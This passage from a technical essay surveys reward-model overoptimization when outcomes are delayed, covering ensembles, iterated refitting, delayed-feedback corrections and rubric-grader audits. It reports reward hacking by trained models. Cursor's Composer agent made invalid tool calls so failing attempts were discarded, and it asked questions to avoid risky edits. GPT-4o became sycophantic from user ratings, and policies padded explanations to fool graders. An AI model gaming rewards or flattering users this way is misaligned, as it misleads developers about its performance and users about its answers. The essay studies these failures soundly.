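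Their theory suggests why merging helps with noisy labels. In a simplified network, if a training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging scores gives that feature a weight of p, while merging, which averages network weights, gives it p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then outweighs one that 20% of runs learn by 4.5 to 1 with averaged scores and by 20 to 1 with merging. Merging therefore suppresses the quirks of individual runs, but a mistake that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight under either method. Merging takes the least compute of the ensemble methods, but it requires shared pretraining, and ensembles with shared pretraining were less effective than those with varied pretraining in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

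### Panels from different developers

A panel of evaluators can be overoptimized even when its models come from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with four language models as evaluators: Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models with fixed weights, plus the Qwen model under training. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. This reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The panel wasn't fully independent, since the policy was one of its own evaluators, and none of the four had learned from outcomes.

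Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules on the same kind of problem. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five judges picked one. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The mean of the five judges found it for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the spread penalty each for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. The differences between the mean and the other rules were all within chance. Averaged over all the judges, going from one judge to five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The evidence is thin, coming from one task and a generator that solves 3% of its problems, but nothing in it suggests that a more sophisticated rule corrects errors that the judges share.

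In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that, under assumptions they call mild, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many models. That result can't hold when the models share an error like C in the worked example, because their average then approaches X + C instead of X.

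### When every member learns from the same few results

Delayed outcomes are close to the worst case for an ensemble, because its predictors share sources of error that adding random seeds doesn't remove. If only one quarter's results have come in, every predictor learns that quarter's peculiarities, such as a hot summer that made produce spoil faster. If the results stop at a cut-off date, every predictor also misses the harm that comes later. And because the current policy's attempts don't have outcomes yet, every predictor has to extrapolate to them from the same older policy's behaviour.

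In the worked example, if limited data doubled the variance of the shared error from 1 to 2, 31% of the selection would be on true quality with five averaged predictors. That is less than the 33% with one predictor when the variance was 1.

Training each predictor on a separate part of the data makes the predictors differ but weakens each one, so Coste and colleagues gave every predictor all the labels. A business with 8,000 comparisons could give each of five predictors only 1,600. Gao and colleagues' predictors did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000. Using different base models is a better source of variety because it requires more computing rather than more outcomes. Another is using predictors that see different evidence, such as one that reads the agent's messages and one that sees only the order book. Predictors fitted to different policies' outcomes would also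 differ more, once those outcomes exist.

I would still use an ensemble here, with the minimum prediction or a penalty for spread when the predictors are small, because each predictor makes some errors the others don't share, and adding a few predictors takes little effort compared with waiting a quarter for outcomes. I wouldn't treat agreement among the predictors as a reason to optimize harder. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the selected answer's error by using known answers to school mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs, which a business completing 1,000 such pairs a quarter would need about 25 years to collect.

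## Refitting the predictor in rounds

*Refitting* means letting the current policy make attempts, collecting their real outcomes, and retraining the predictor with those outcomes included. If the policy is exploiting an error in the predictor, these new records can correct it. Averaging several predictors can't do this when they all learned the error from the same old records.

In the earlier worked example, the predictor badly overrated one in 1,000 of the starting policy's attempts, but 63% of best-of-1000 winners were badly overrated. Collecting outcomes for 100 winners would therefore give about 63 badly overrated attempts, while finding as many by sampling from the starting policy would take about 63,000 attempts.

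Once the refitted predictor scores those attempts correctly, best-of-1000 goes back to choosing ordinary ones, and true success rises from 0.36 to about 0.90. Suppose a second overrated kind turns up once in 100,000 attempts. It is selected about 1% of the time at n = 1000 and 63% of the time at n = 100,000. A round of refitting therefore repairs the errors that appear under the current optimization pressure but leaves rarer ones that appear under stronger optimization.

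### Four rounds with an artificial judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this loop with a gold-standard model as the judge in place of people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model against a reward model. The gold-standard model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the predictors 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

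In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge marked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new predictor on those labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration that had only four seeds because of limited resources. Every 300 steps, they measured predicted and true scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

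The KL penalty was very weak. With a weight of 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 of reward. In the first round, true scores fell below zero once the policy moved farther than roughly 200 nats.

A developer can train each new predictor on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a mixed sample of 1,000 from all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the mixed sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. All three kept the true score positive at distances where it had collapsed in the first round.

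The version with only the latest labels gives the clearest evidence that fresh labels help. Its first and last predictors each learned from 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement must come from which policy's answers the judge compared. However, this was the configuration with four seeds. Keeping all labels also quadruples the data by the fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues attribute that version's lead to the extra data. They did not test 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, which would have shown how much of the gain more old labels could provide.

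The second choice was whether to use the newest predictor alone, the mean or the minimum of all predictors so far, or a single model with their averaged weights. At 70 million parameters, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest predictor. At 160 million, the mean and the minimum improved a lot and came close to the results of keeping all the data.

An ensemble of old and new predictors differs from an ordinary one because the old predictors were not trained on the latest exploit. If three old predictors score the exploit 0.99 and the newest scores it 0.05, the mean is still 0.76. Taking the minimum gives 0.05, but also keeps any score that an old predictor wrongly set too low.

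The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed over the rounds, with little further gain after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round whatever the design. Wolf and colleagues also found a problem that the averages did not fully show: the full distributions of predicted and true scores diverged again as each policy moved far from its start, most quickly in the first round.

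More rounds are not guaranteed to reach the ideal end point, a predictor that stays the same when the developer refits it on the behaviour it has produced. Repeated refitting provably converges to such a predictor if, among other conditions, a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning can break that condition. If a predictor scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51, lowering the second score by 0.02 reverses which answer training favours.

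### Why a policy may not recover

The third choice was whether each round's policy should start from the base policy, the last round's policy, or a blend of the last policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from. Restarting from the base was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started from the blend improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

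Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, or loss of variety in the policy's answers. This loss is hard to reverse. Suppose the base policy gives a good answer 20% of the time, and overoptimization cuts that to 0.1% while an exploit takes up the rest. The refitted predictor now scores the good answer 1 and the exploit 0. The policy gradient towards the good answer is then 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for the base policy and about 0.001 for the damaged one. Training also has to sample the good answer before it can reinforce it, and 77% of batches of 256 answers from the damaged policy would not contain it.

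The fresh labels are also less useful. If the damaged policy writes both answers in each comparison, about 998 of every 1,000 pairs compare one exploit with another, and only two include a better answer. Restarting from the base policy avoids both problems. It discards whatever the earlier rounds achieved in the policy, but the predictor retains what it learned about the exploit.

Choudhury's household agent avoided this collapse even though each round continued from the last, perhaps because selecting versions on validation games kept badly overoptimized ones from becoming the next starting point. Wolf and colleagues similarly recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the base model. Both precautions require real outcomes before the next round begins.

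### The same loop with 90-day outcomes

Wolf and colleagues completed all four rounds of a run in about 35 hours on one graphics processor, because the judge labels answers immediately. Suppose instead that each outcome takes 90 days, every attempt in a round starts on the same day, and training takes no time.

| Round | Predictor learns from | New policy starts work | Its own outcomes are known |
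|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting policy | Day 90 | Day 180 |
| 2 | Round 1 policy | Day 180 | Day 270 |
| 3 | Round 2 policy | Day 270 | Day 360 |
| 4 | Round 3 policy | Day 360 | Day 450 |

If gathering enough attempts takes 30 days, a round lasts 120 days and four rounds last 16 months. The fourth policy starts work after about a year, and its results take another quarter to arrive.

Every predictor in the table scores a policy newer than the data it was trained on. This also happens with instant labels, but then the next round reveals the predictor's errors within hours. With delayed labels, a policy that has learned to exploit those errors runs the business for 90 days before anyone sees the result.

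Updating more often does not shorten this lag. If a developer retrains every week on whatever outcomes have come in, the predictor's newest outcomes always come from the policy of 13 versions ago. Thirteen small updates can move the policy as far from that evidence as one large update, so a limit on how far the policy may move has to cover the whole 90 days. Limiting each update separately is not enough.

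Delay also weakens the case for keeping all past data. The artificial judge's standard was the same in every round, so its oldest labels were as valid as its newest, but after a year of refitting, a business's oldest outcomes reflect last year's prices and customers.

### Labels that have not matured

An obvious shortcut is to refit early on partial results. Online advertisers have studied this for over a decade. They predict whether someone who clicks an advertisement will go on to buy, which they call a *conversion*. Chapelle (2014) reported in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* that a conversion can come up to a month after the click. If a predictor is trained today, its training data count every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure, including those that will lead to one next week. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) write in *TWICE* that "fresh supervision is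 incomplete, while complete supervision is stale".

The false failures are mostly recent attempts. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) gives an example with 30 days of records and a 7-day conversion window, where any failure recorded in the last 7 days may be wrong. With 90-day outcomes and a year of records, any failure recorded in the last quarter may be wrong, and that quarter contains all the evidence about the current policy.

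This is a bias, and more data doesn't average it away. The chance of a success that shows by age o is the chance of eventual success times the share of successes that arrive by then:

$$p_o(x) = p_v(x)\,F(o \mid x)$$

where v is the full waiting period. Suppose one sales approach succeeds 50% of the time and 80% of its successes show within 30 days, while a slower approach succeeds 60% of the time and shows only 30% of its successes by then. The 30-day success rates are 40% and 18%. A predictor fitted to them strongly favours the worse approach, and optimization will follow it.

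The bias also penalizes new behavior. Suppose the old policy's mature records show 50% success, and a better policy has a true success rate of 60% but half its successes are still to come. The new policy's records show only 30% success, so refitting teaches the predictor to give lower scores to whatever that policy does differently.

If failures show up later than successes instead, the bias reverses and is more dangerous. A restaurant that gradually stops ordering after a few incomplete deliveries still looks like a loyal customer for the first weeks, so refitting on those weeks would raise the predictor's score for the shortages that are driving it away.

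### Correcting for the wait

Chapelle's remedy adds a second model, which predicts the delay. Let p be the chance of eventual success and assume that the delay is exponential with rate λ. An attempt that succeeded after d days then has likelihood $p\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$. One with no success after e days has likelihood $1-p+pe^{-\lambda e}$, because either it will never succeed or its success is still on the way. The chance that an unresolved attempt will still succeed is

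$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda e}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda e}}.$$

With p = 0.5 and an average delay of 30 days, an attempt that is still unresolved has a 42% chance of eventually succeeding after 10 days and a 5% chance after 90. It therefore counts as 0.58 of a failure after 10 days and 0.95 of a failure after 90.

Later methods need less of an assumption about the shape of the delay. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, split the waiting period into windows and give each its own output. An output learns from a failure only once its window has fully elapsed. If $h_b$ is the chance of success in window b, given none earlier, the overall chance is

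$$1-\prod_b(1-h_b).$$

With three 30-day windows and chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each conditional on no earlier success, the overall chance of success is about 50%. After 30 days, the output for the first window can use the current policy's attempts, well before the other outputs can.

In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) compared ways to train without waiting for delayed outcomes. Their pipeline records every click immediately as a failure, then adds a duplicate marked as a success if a purchase follows. With a steady flow of clicks and a purchase rate p, each click adds one failure and an average of p successes, so the predictor learns b = p/(1+p). Dividing b by 1 − b recovers p. This correction requires a steady flow, because a policy that started last week has already added a failure for every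 click but few of its eventual successes.

A moderate wait for labels can also be better than either extreme. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proves that it can beat immediate labels when the time for collecting data is fixed.

The strongest evidence that frequent refitting can work with slow outcomes comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Li, Sha and colleagues updated a predictor of 30-day purchases every hour. Each click trains the main predictor once, by default an hour after the click, and later purchases train only the delay model. On a public set of 15.6 million clicks, their predictor ranked a buyer above a non-buyer 84.1% of the time. Treating clicks without a purchase after an hour as failures gave 83.5%, and using the mature labels, which no live system could have in time, gave 84.3%.

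They then ran the method on 10% of live traffic for eight days and waited the full 30 days before counting results. Conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over the existing system. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions moved from 0.961 to 0.990.

The corrections assume that delays stay roughly constant. Li, Sha and colleagues state this assumption and say that it holds only approximately in production. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays in advertising differ between advertisers and can change over time. The policy being optimized can also change the delays. Suppose 40% of customers eventually renew, half of them within 30 days. A new policy uses false deadlines to make customers decide sooner, so 80% of renewals come within 30 days, but the total stays at 40%. The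 30-day rate rises from 20% to 32%. A correction based on the old delays divides this by 0.5 and predicts that 64% will eventually renew.

The multi-window design has the same weakness. Its later outputs still reflect older policies, so if the false deadlines also reduce renewals in the third month, the estimate won't show the drop until that month is over.

### Refitting every few hours in coding assistants

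Some products get feedback fast enough to avoid most of this. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes training the suggestion model on whether users accept its suggestions. The team considered the usual approach, which filters out weak suggestions with a separate predictor of acceptance, but chose to train the model directly.

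In the company's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets zero, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs user responses to the current version of the model, so at each step the company releases a new version and collects data for 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain was fewer interruptions.

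Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), producing a new version as often as every five hours. They say that training on data from an older version would raise the risk of overoptimization. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

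The developers also disclosed two exploits. In one, the training program originally discarded any attempt in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, a task with a 20% chance of success would yield −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt would yield 0. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

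The second exploit involved the part of the reward that depends on the agent's edits. The agent could not lose reward for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Refitting the predictor every five hours could not have removed the first exploit, because the discarded attempts never reached the training data, and new data corrects only errors that show up in its labels. A developer whose outcomes arrive slowly could recreate the same problem by dropping every attempt still unresolved after 90 days, since a policy could then avoid recorded failures by leaving difficult tasks open.

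Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide than a benchmark does, and that each exploit works as a bug report. This requires a reward that captures what users want. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used fresh feedback but did not meet that condition. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. Its offline evaluations had missed the problem, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a machine-learning newsletter article, reports that favourable A/B tests had persuaded the company to launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

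Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer tasks in the background, though users will then be judging finished pieces of work. At five hours per version, a product whose outcomes took 90 days would go through 432 versions before the first one's results came in.

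## Checking a predictor while the outcomes are still pending

For all 432 of those versions, the developer would have no true scores, and so could not compute the gap between predicted and true scores. Without the outcomes, a developer can still test the predictor before training starts, or track a measurement that should change when the gap widens.

### A panel that never supplies the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model, the grader, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited. The grader wasn't fitted to real outcomes, so it isn't strictly a predictor, but the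 first model trained against it as it would against one.

They ran the training with two graders in each subject. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts never entered the reward.

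The measure looks only at what the policy has just learned to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues computed

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

over all criteria, where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the grader credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the newly credited criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the share of wrong credits is 30%. If only two members reject it, the share is zero, so the measure probably errs on the low side.

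| Run | Wrong credits at first | Wrong credits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine with the weak grader and ended about 25 points higher. Ordinary grader error probably explains part of the 39%, since a criterion that an answer newly satisfies is often borderline. It can't easily explain the rise, because the grader stayed the same.

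Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians, split the same way. The weak-grader medical run peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The strong-grader run improved until step 350, reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. Each configuration had only one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' pass-or-fail labels, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong grader did as well as the panel members, some of the credits counted as wrong in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak grader's result is less open to this doubt. It is also more worrying, because a grader that scored about four points lower on ordinary answers was used in a run that ended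 in decline.

### What the panel could not see

Unlike the members of an ensemble, the panel isn't used in training, so optimization doesn't select for errors that only the panel makes. The panel can still make the same errors as the grader. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one.

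The panel also shared the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three models to compare answers from the strong-grader medical run with answers from the untrained policy. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% checked whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. HealthBench has a milder version of this imbalance, which may be one reason the strong-grader run did well there.

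A business would face the same limit. Stronger models that re-scored a purchasing agent's mornings from the same sales records could catch a predictor that misreads the records, but not a loss that the records don't yet contain, such as a restaurant starting to order less three weeks later.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tried a warning sign that needs only the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the same policy couldn't see the rubric. This difference shrinks while training teaches the policy the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward was still rising. The signal worked, but using it improved the panel's score only slightly.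 In the weak-grader medical runs, across the three policy sizes, stopping at the signal gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the highest training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

It also depends on good instructions. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it could read the rubric. A developer who could describe in that much detail what produces a good quarter would have less need for a predictor.

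### An audit before training starts

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the panel with exact ground truth. In its task, a software gate allows or blocks a request based on ten facts about it, such as the tool involved and the user's authorization level. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain which facts decided the case. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can find every smallest set of facts that determines the decision and score an explanation exactly. The score falls if the explanation omits a deciding fact or cites an irrelevant one.

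The researchers then introduced errors into this exact scorer in several ways. Before any training, they tested each flawed scorer on prepared explanations, which ranged from faithful to padded with irrelevant facts. The main measure in this audit is the *selection error*, the chance that the scorer prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They also recorded whether the scorer was too generous or too harsh on average. Every policy started from a true score of 0.73 and trained for 150 steps. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

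| What the scorer checks | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Cited facts, without telling similar ones apart | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Whether the deciding facts are among those cited | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Cited facts, with a random 15% misread | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Whether the cited facts are enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
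| Only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The scorer in the fifth row has an obvious loophole, since a policy can always satisfy it by citing every fact. In one late example, the policy cited eight facts, though only three decided the case. On held-out cases, the scorer gave the trained policy 0.94, while the true score had dropped from 0.73 to 0.67.

Selection error alone isn't enough for the forecast, as the last row shows. A scorer that checks only the decision can't rank explanations, yet it did less damage. Every answer soon received full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal, much like the tied groups in Bansal and colleagues' wholesaler. The forecast therefore also needs a short pilot run to measure how often answers to the same question get different scores.

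One forecast contradicted the researchers' expectation. A language model used as the scorer gave the starting policy 0.88 when the true value was 0.73, and the researchers expected the policy to exploit it. The audit found that the scorer made few ranking errors and was slightly harsh on average. In a single run, the policy ended at 0.87, the same as with the exact scorer.

Repeat runs reproduced the direction of the result, but the effect was smaller. Ten repeats of the fifth row on different software, some with another model, all ended below the exact scorer, seven by more than two standard errors. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the causes the researchers tested accounts for the difference. The prepared explanations also included padded ones, and padding is the trick the policy later found. A developer with old attempts whose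 outcomes are known could run the same audit, but it would only test for tricks that somebody had thought to include.

### Errors in the policy's favour

Generous scorers did more damage than harsh ones with the same selection error. In the first set of runs, the loss in true score was roughly

$$\beta\, s\, u,$$

where s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps in which answers to the same question got different scores, and β is 1.81 for generous scorers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, a generous scorer costs 0.22 and a harsh one 0.09. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after those runs had finished, and its constants changed on the second set of software. The generous scorers were still worse there, by a factor of 3.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

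Selection explains much of the asymmetry. In the worked example near the start, one overrated attempt in 1,000 was enough to ruin best-of-1000. If the predictor instead gave one ordinary attempt in 1,000, chosen at random, a score of zero, true success would fall by about a millionth, because another attempt would win in its place.

Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because an overrated behaviour becomes more common and then supplies more of the next batch's reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive this for a grader that accepts or rejects answers. At a given point in training, the push towards wrong answers is stronger when a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong. In a small simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and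 when 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

Scoring a policy too low can also harm training. Scorers that misread many facts at random scored the policy too low on average, and at a 30% error rate the true score ended at 0.64, as bad as the worst padded run. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a test on school mathematics problems in which Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues found random false rejections more damaging than random false acceptances, which give a policy no particular behaviour to move towards. But a harsh scorer at least doesn't mislead the developer into thinking that training went well. In the 30% run, the scorer reported 0.46, below the true score.

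### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that looking for odd patterns in the training data, whether in the answers, the scores or the policy's updates, can't in general reveal the grader's errors. Suppose two worlds have the same grader, questions and starting policy, but every accepted answer is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

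Knowing that the grader accepted some wrong answers isn't enough to correct for them either, because its recorded verdicts are consistent with many different assignments of right and wrong to the accepted answers. A correction that suppresses wrong answers under one assignment suppresses right ones under another. The proof assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, and it rules out guarantees but not useful hints. The rubric-based warning sign is one such hint because it uses the text of the rubric, which the verdicts don't contain.

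Their language-model experiment shows how large the hidden error can be. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The remedy was to reveal whether some accepted answers were correct. Each update then also lowered the probability of the answers that had turned out to be wrong, after removing the part of that change that would have slowed the rise in acceptance. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them. That is encouraging for a developer who can make only a few checks, but these audits were immediate. When outcomes take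 90 days, the developer has to wait that long for the audit results. A human expert could review a sample of attempts sooner, but would also be predicting the outcome.

### High accuracy on runs that nobody optimized

Many outcome predictors score well on recorded runs. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents Precog-RM, which converts each action and each environment reply into a vector and maps the whole run to a point. Given a few finished runs of the same task, it checks whether a new run's point is closer to the average point of the successful runs or of the failed ones. On held-out tasks from three benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95.

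AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the true outcome is either success or failure, AUROC equals one minus the selection error in Arunkumar and colleagues' audit. Scores affect AUROC only through their ranking, so adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change it. AUROC also depends on which runs the test includes.

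The worked example with one overrated attempt in 1,000 illustrates the second point. On the policy's ordinary attempts, the AUROC is 0.803. Including the overrated attempts lowers it to 0.802, a change too small for any test to detect. On the winners of many best-of-1000 selections, it is about 0.07, because nearly all the failures have the highest score. The same problem occurred with two real mathematics scorers. Gadetsky and colleagues found them equally good at choosing among finished answers, but a difference between them appeared after training.

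Precog-RM was under mild optimization pressure when Gill and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter customer-service agent. They stopped each attempt at a task as soon as the predictor was confident and used the predicted result as the reward. Training without early stopping raised the agent's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. The rate reached 31.9% when early stopping saved 47% of the computation, and 28.3% when it saved 63%. These are averages of three training runs that differed by three or four points, so only the larger drop is likely to be real.

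When a run is stopped early, its real outcome is also never observed, so the prediction can't be checked. Late in training, average reward was between 0.29 and 0.37 in the versions with early stopping and 0.30 without it. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that predicted rewards introduced no bias. But predictions that were too high would also produce rewards at the upper end of that range without better test results. Some versions forced 4 of every 16 runs to finish, and comparing predictions with real results on those runs would help settle whether the predictions were biased.

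*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to shorten benchmark runs. Its classifiers use counts of edits and tests, error messages and other features of a partial run, and stop the run once the result looks clear. Trained on other agents' runs, they correctly predicted the outcomes of 89% to 97% of the runs they stopped and saved 13% to 26% of the steps, with little change to the agents' rankings. This works for benchmarking because no agent is trained against the classifiers.

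The classifiers did less well when the software around the model was unfamiliar. At one threshold on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 81.8% of predicted successes were correct when the classifiers had seen the agent's software but not its model. When they had seen the model but not the software, 69.0% of predicted successes and 91.8% of predicted failures were correct. So nearly a third of the predicted successes in the second case were wrong before any optimization, and these errors favour the agent. An agent trained on the predictions could also learn to imitate features such as running tests after an edit.

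### How seldom anyone runs the pressure test

In robotics, real outcomes are slow and expensive to obtain. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour, from human judges to learned reward models. It distinguishes uses in which an optimizer searches for high-scoring behaviour from uses in which none does. Average accuracy is a reasonable test for a score used to choose training demonstrations or rank finished policies. But one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to make a score unusable as a training reward.

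Only one of the 13 resources they list for checking such scores, or for ranking policies with them, provides evidence about using the scores as a training reward. They call the question of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned scorer "largely undeveloped". They found no shared benchmark for it, and the existing claims of robustness come from each reward model's own developers.

The one exception, GE-Sim 2.0, measured the same learned judge's accuracy on recorded video of robot tasks and on video generated by a model of the robot's surroundings. The two accuracies differed by eight points, which the paper attributes to artifacts in the generated video. No policy had been optimized to find those artifacts.

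## A newspaper that optimized predicted long-term revenue

Researchers can seldom compare a robot's learned score with its real results after optimization. A business with many customers can do so more often, if it waits for the outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used predicted revenue to target discounts to subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. They checked the method against actual revenue 18 months after the first discounts.

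The newspaper wanted to keep digital subscribers who might otherwise cancel. In August 2018 it gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers a discount for eight weeks, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. It chose them partly at random, with better odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. In a second experiment in July 2019, it gave 5,688 of about 95,000 subscribers one of six offers, ranging from a thank-you email to a larger discount.

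The eight-week discount costs the newspaper $15.52 per subscriber. The newspaper recovers that cost if the discount keeps a subscriber for a little over two extra weeks at full price, but it loses money on anyone who would have stayed anyway. The goal was therefore to learn which subscribers should get the discount to maximize revenue over three years. Waiting to measure that revenue would have limited the newspaper to one campaign every three years.

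### Six months in place of three years

Yang and colleagues used a *surrogate index*, a method that Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang had proposed for estimating the long-term effects of a treatment. It is a predictor fitted to old records in which the long-term outcome is already known:

$$\tilde Y = E_H[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

Y is long-term revenue, and X is what the newspaper knew about a subscriber before the offer. S is the early signs, which were revenue over the first six months and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website. H marks the historical records, which ran from 2015 to 2018 for the first experiment. The index for a new subscriber is the average long-term revenue of past subscribers with the same X and S.

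The method rests on three assumptions. The offers must be random, given X, and every subscriber must have some chance of getting each one. The experimenters can ensure this.

*Surrogacy* is harder to satisfy. If A is the offer, it requires

$$A \perp Y \mid S, X,$$

which means that once we know a subscriber's early signs, knowing whether they got the discount tells us nothing more about their later revenue. This holds if the discount affects later revenue only through the first six months of payments and reading. It fails if the discount teaches people to expect another one next year and nothing in those six months shows it.

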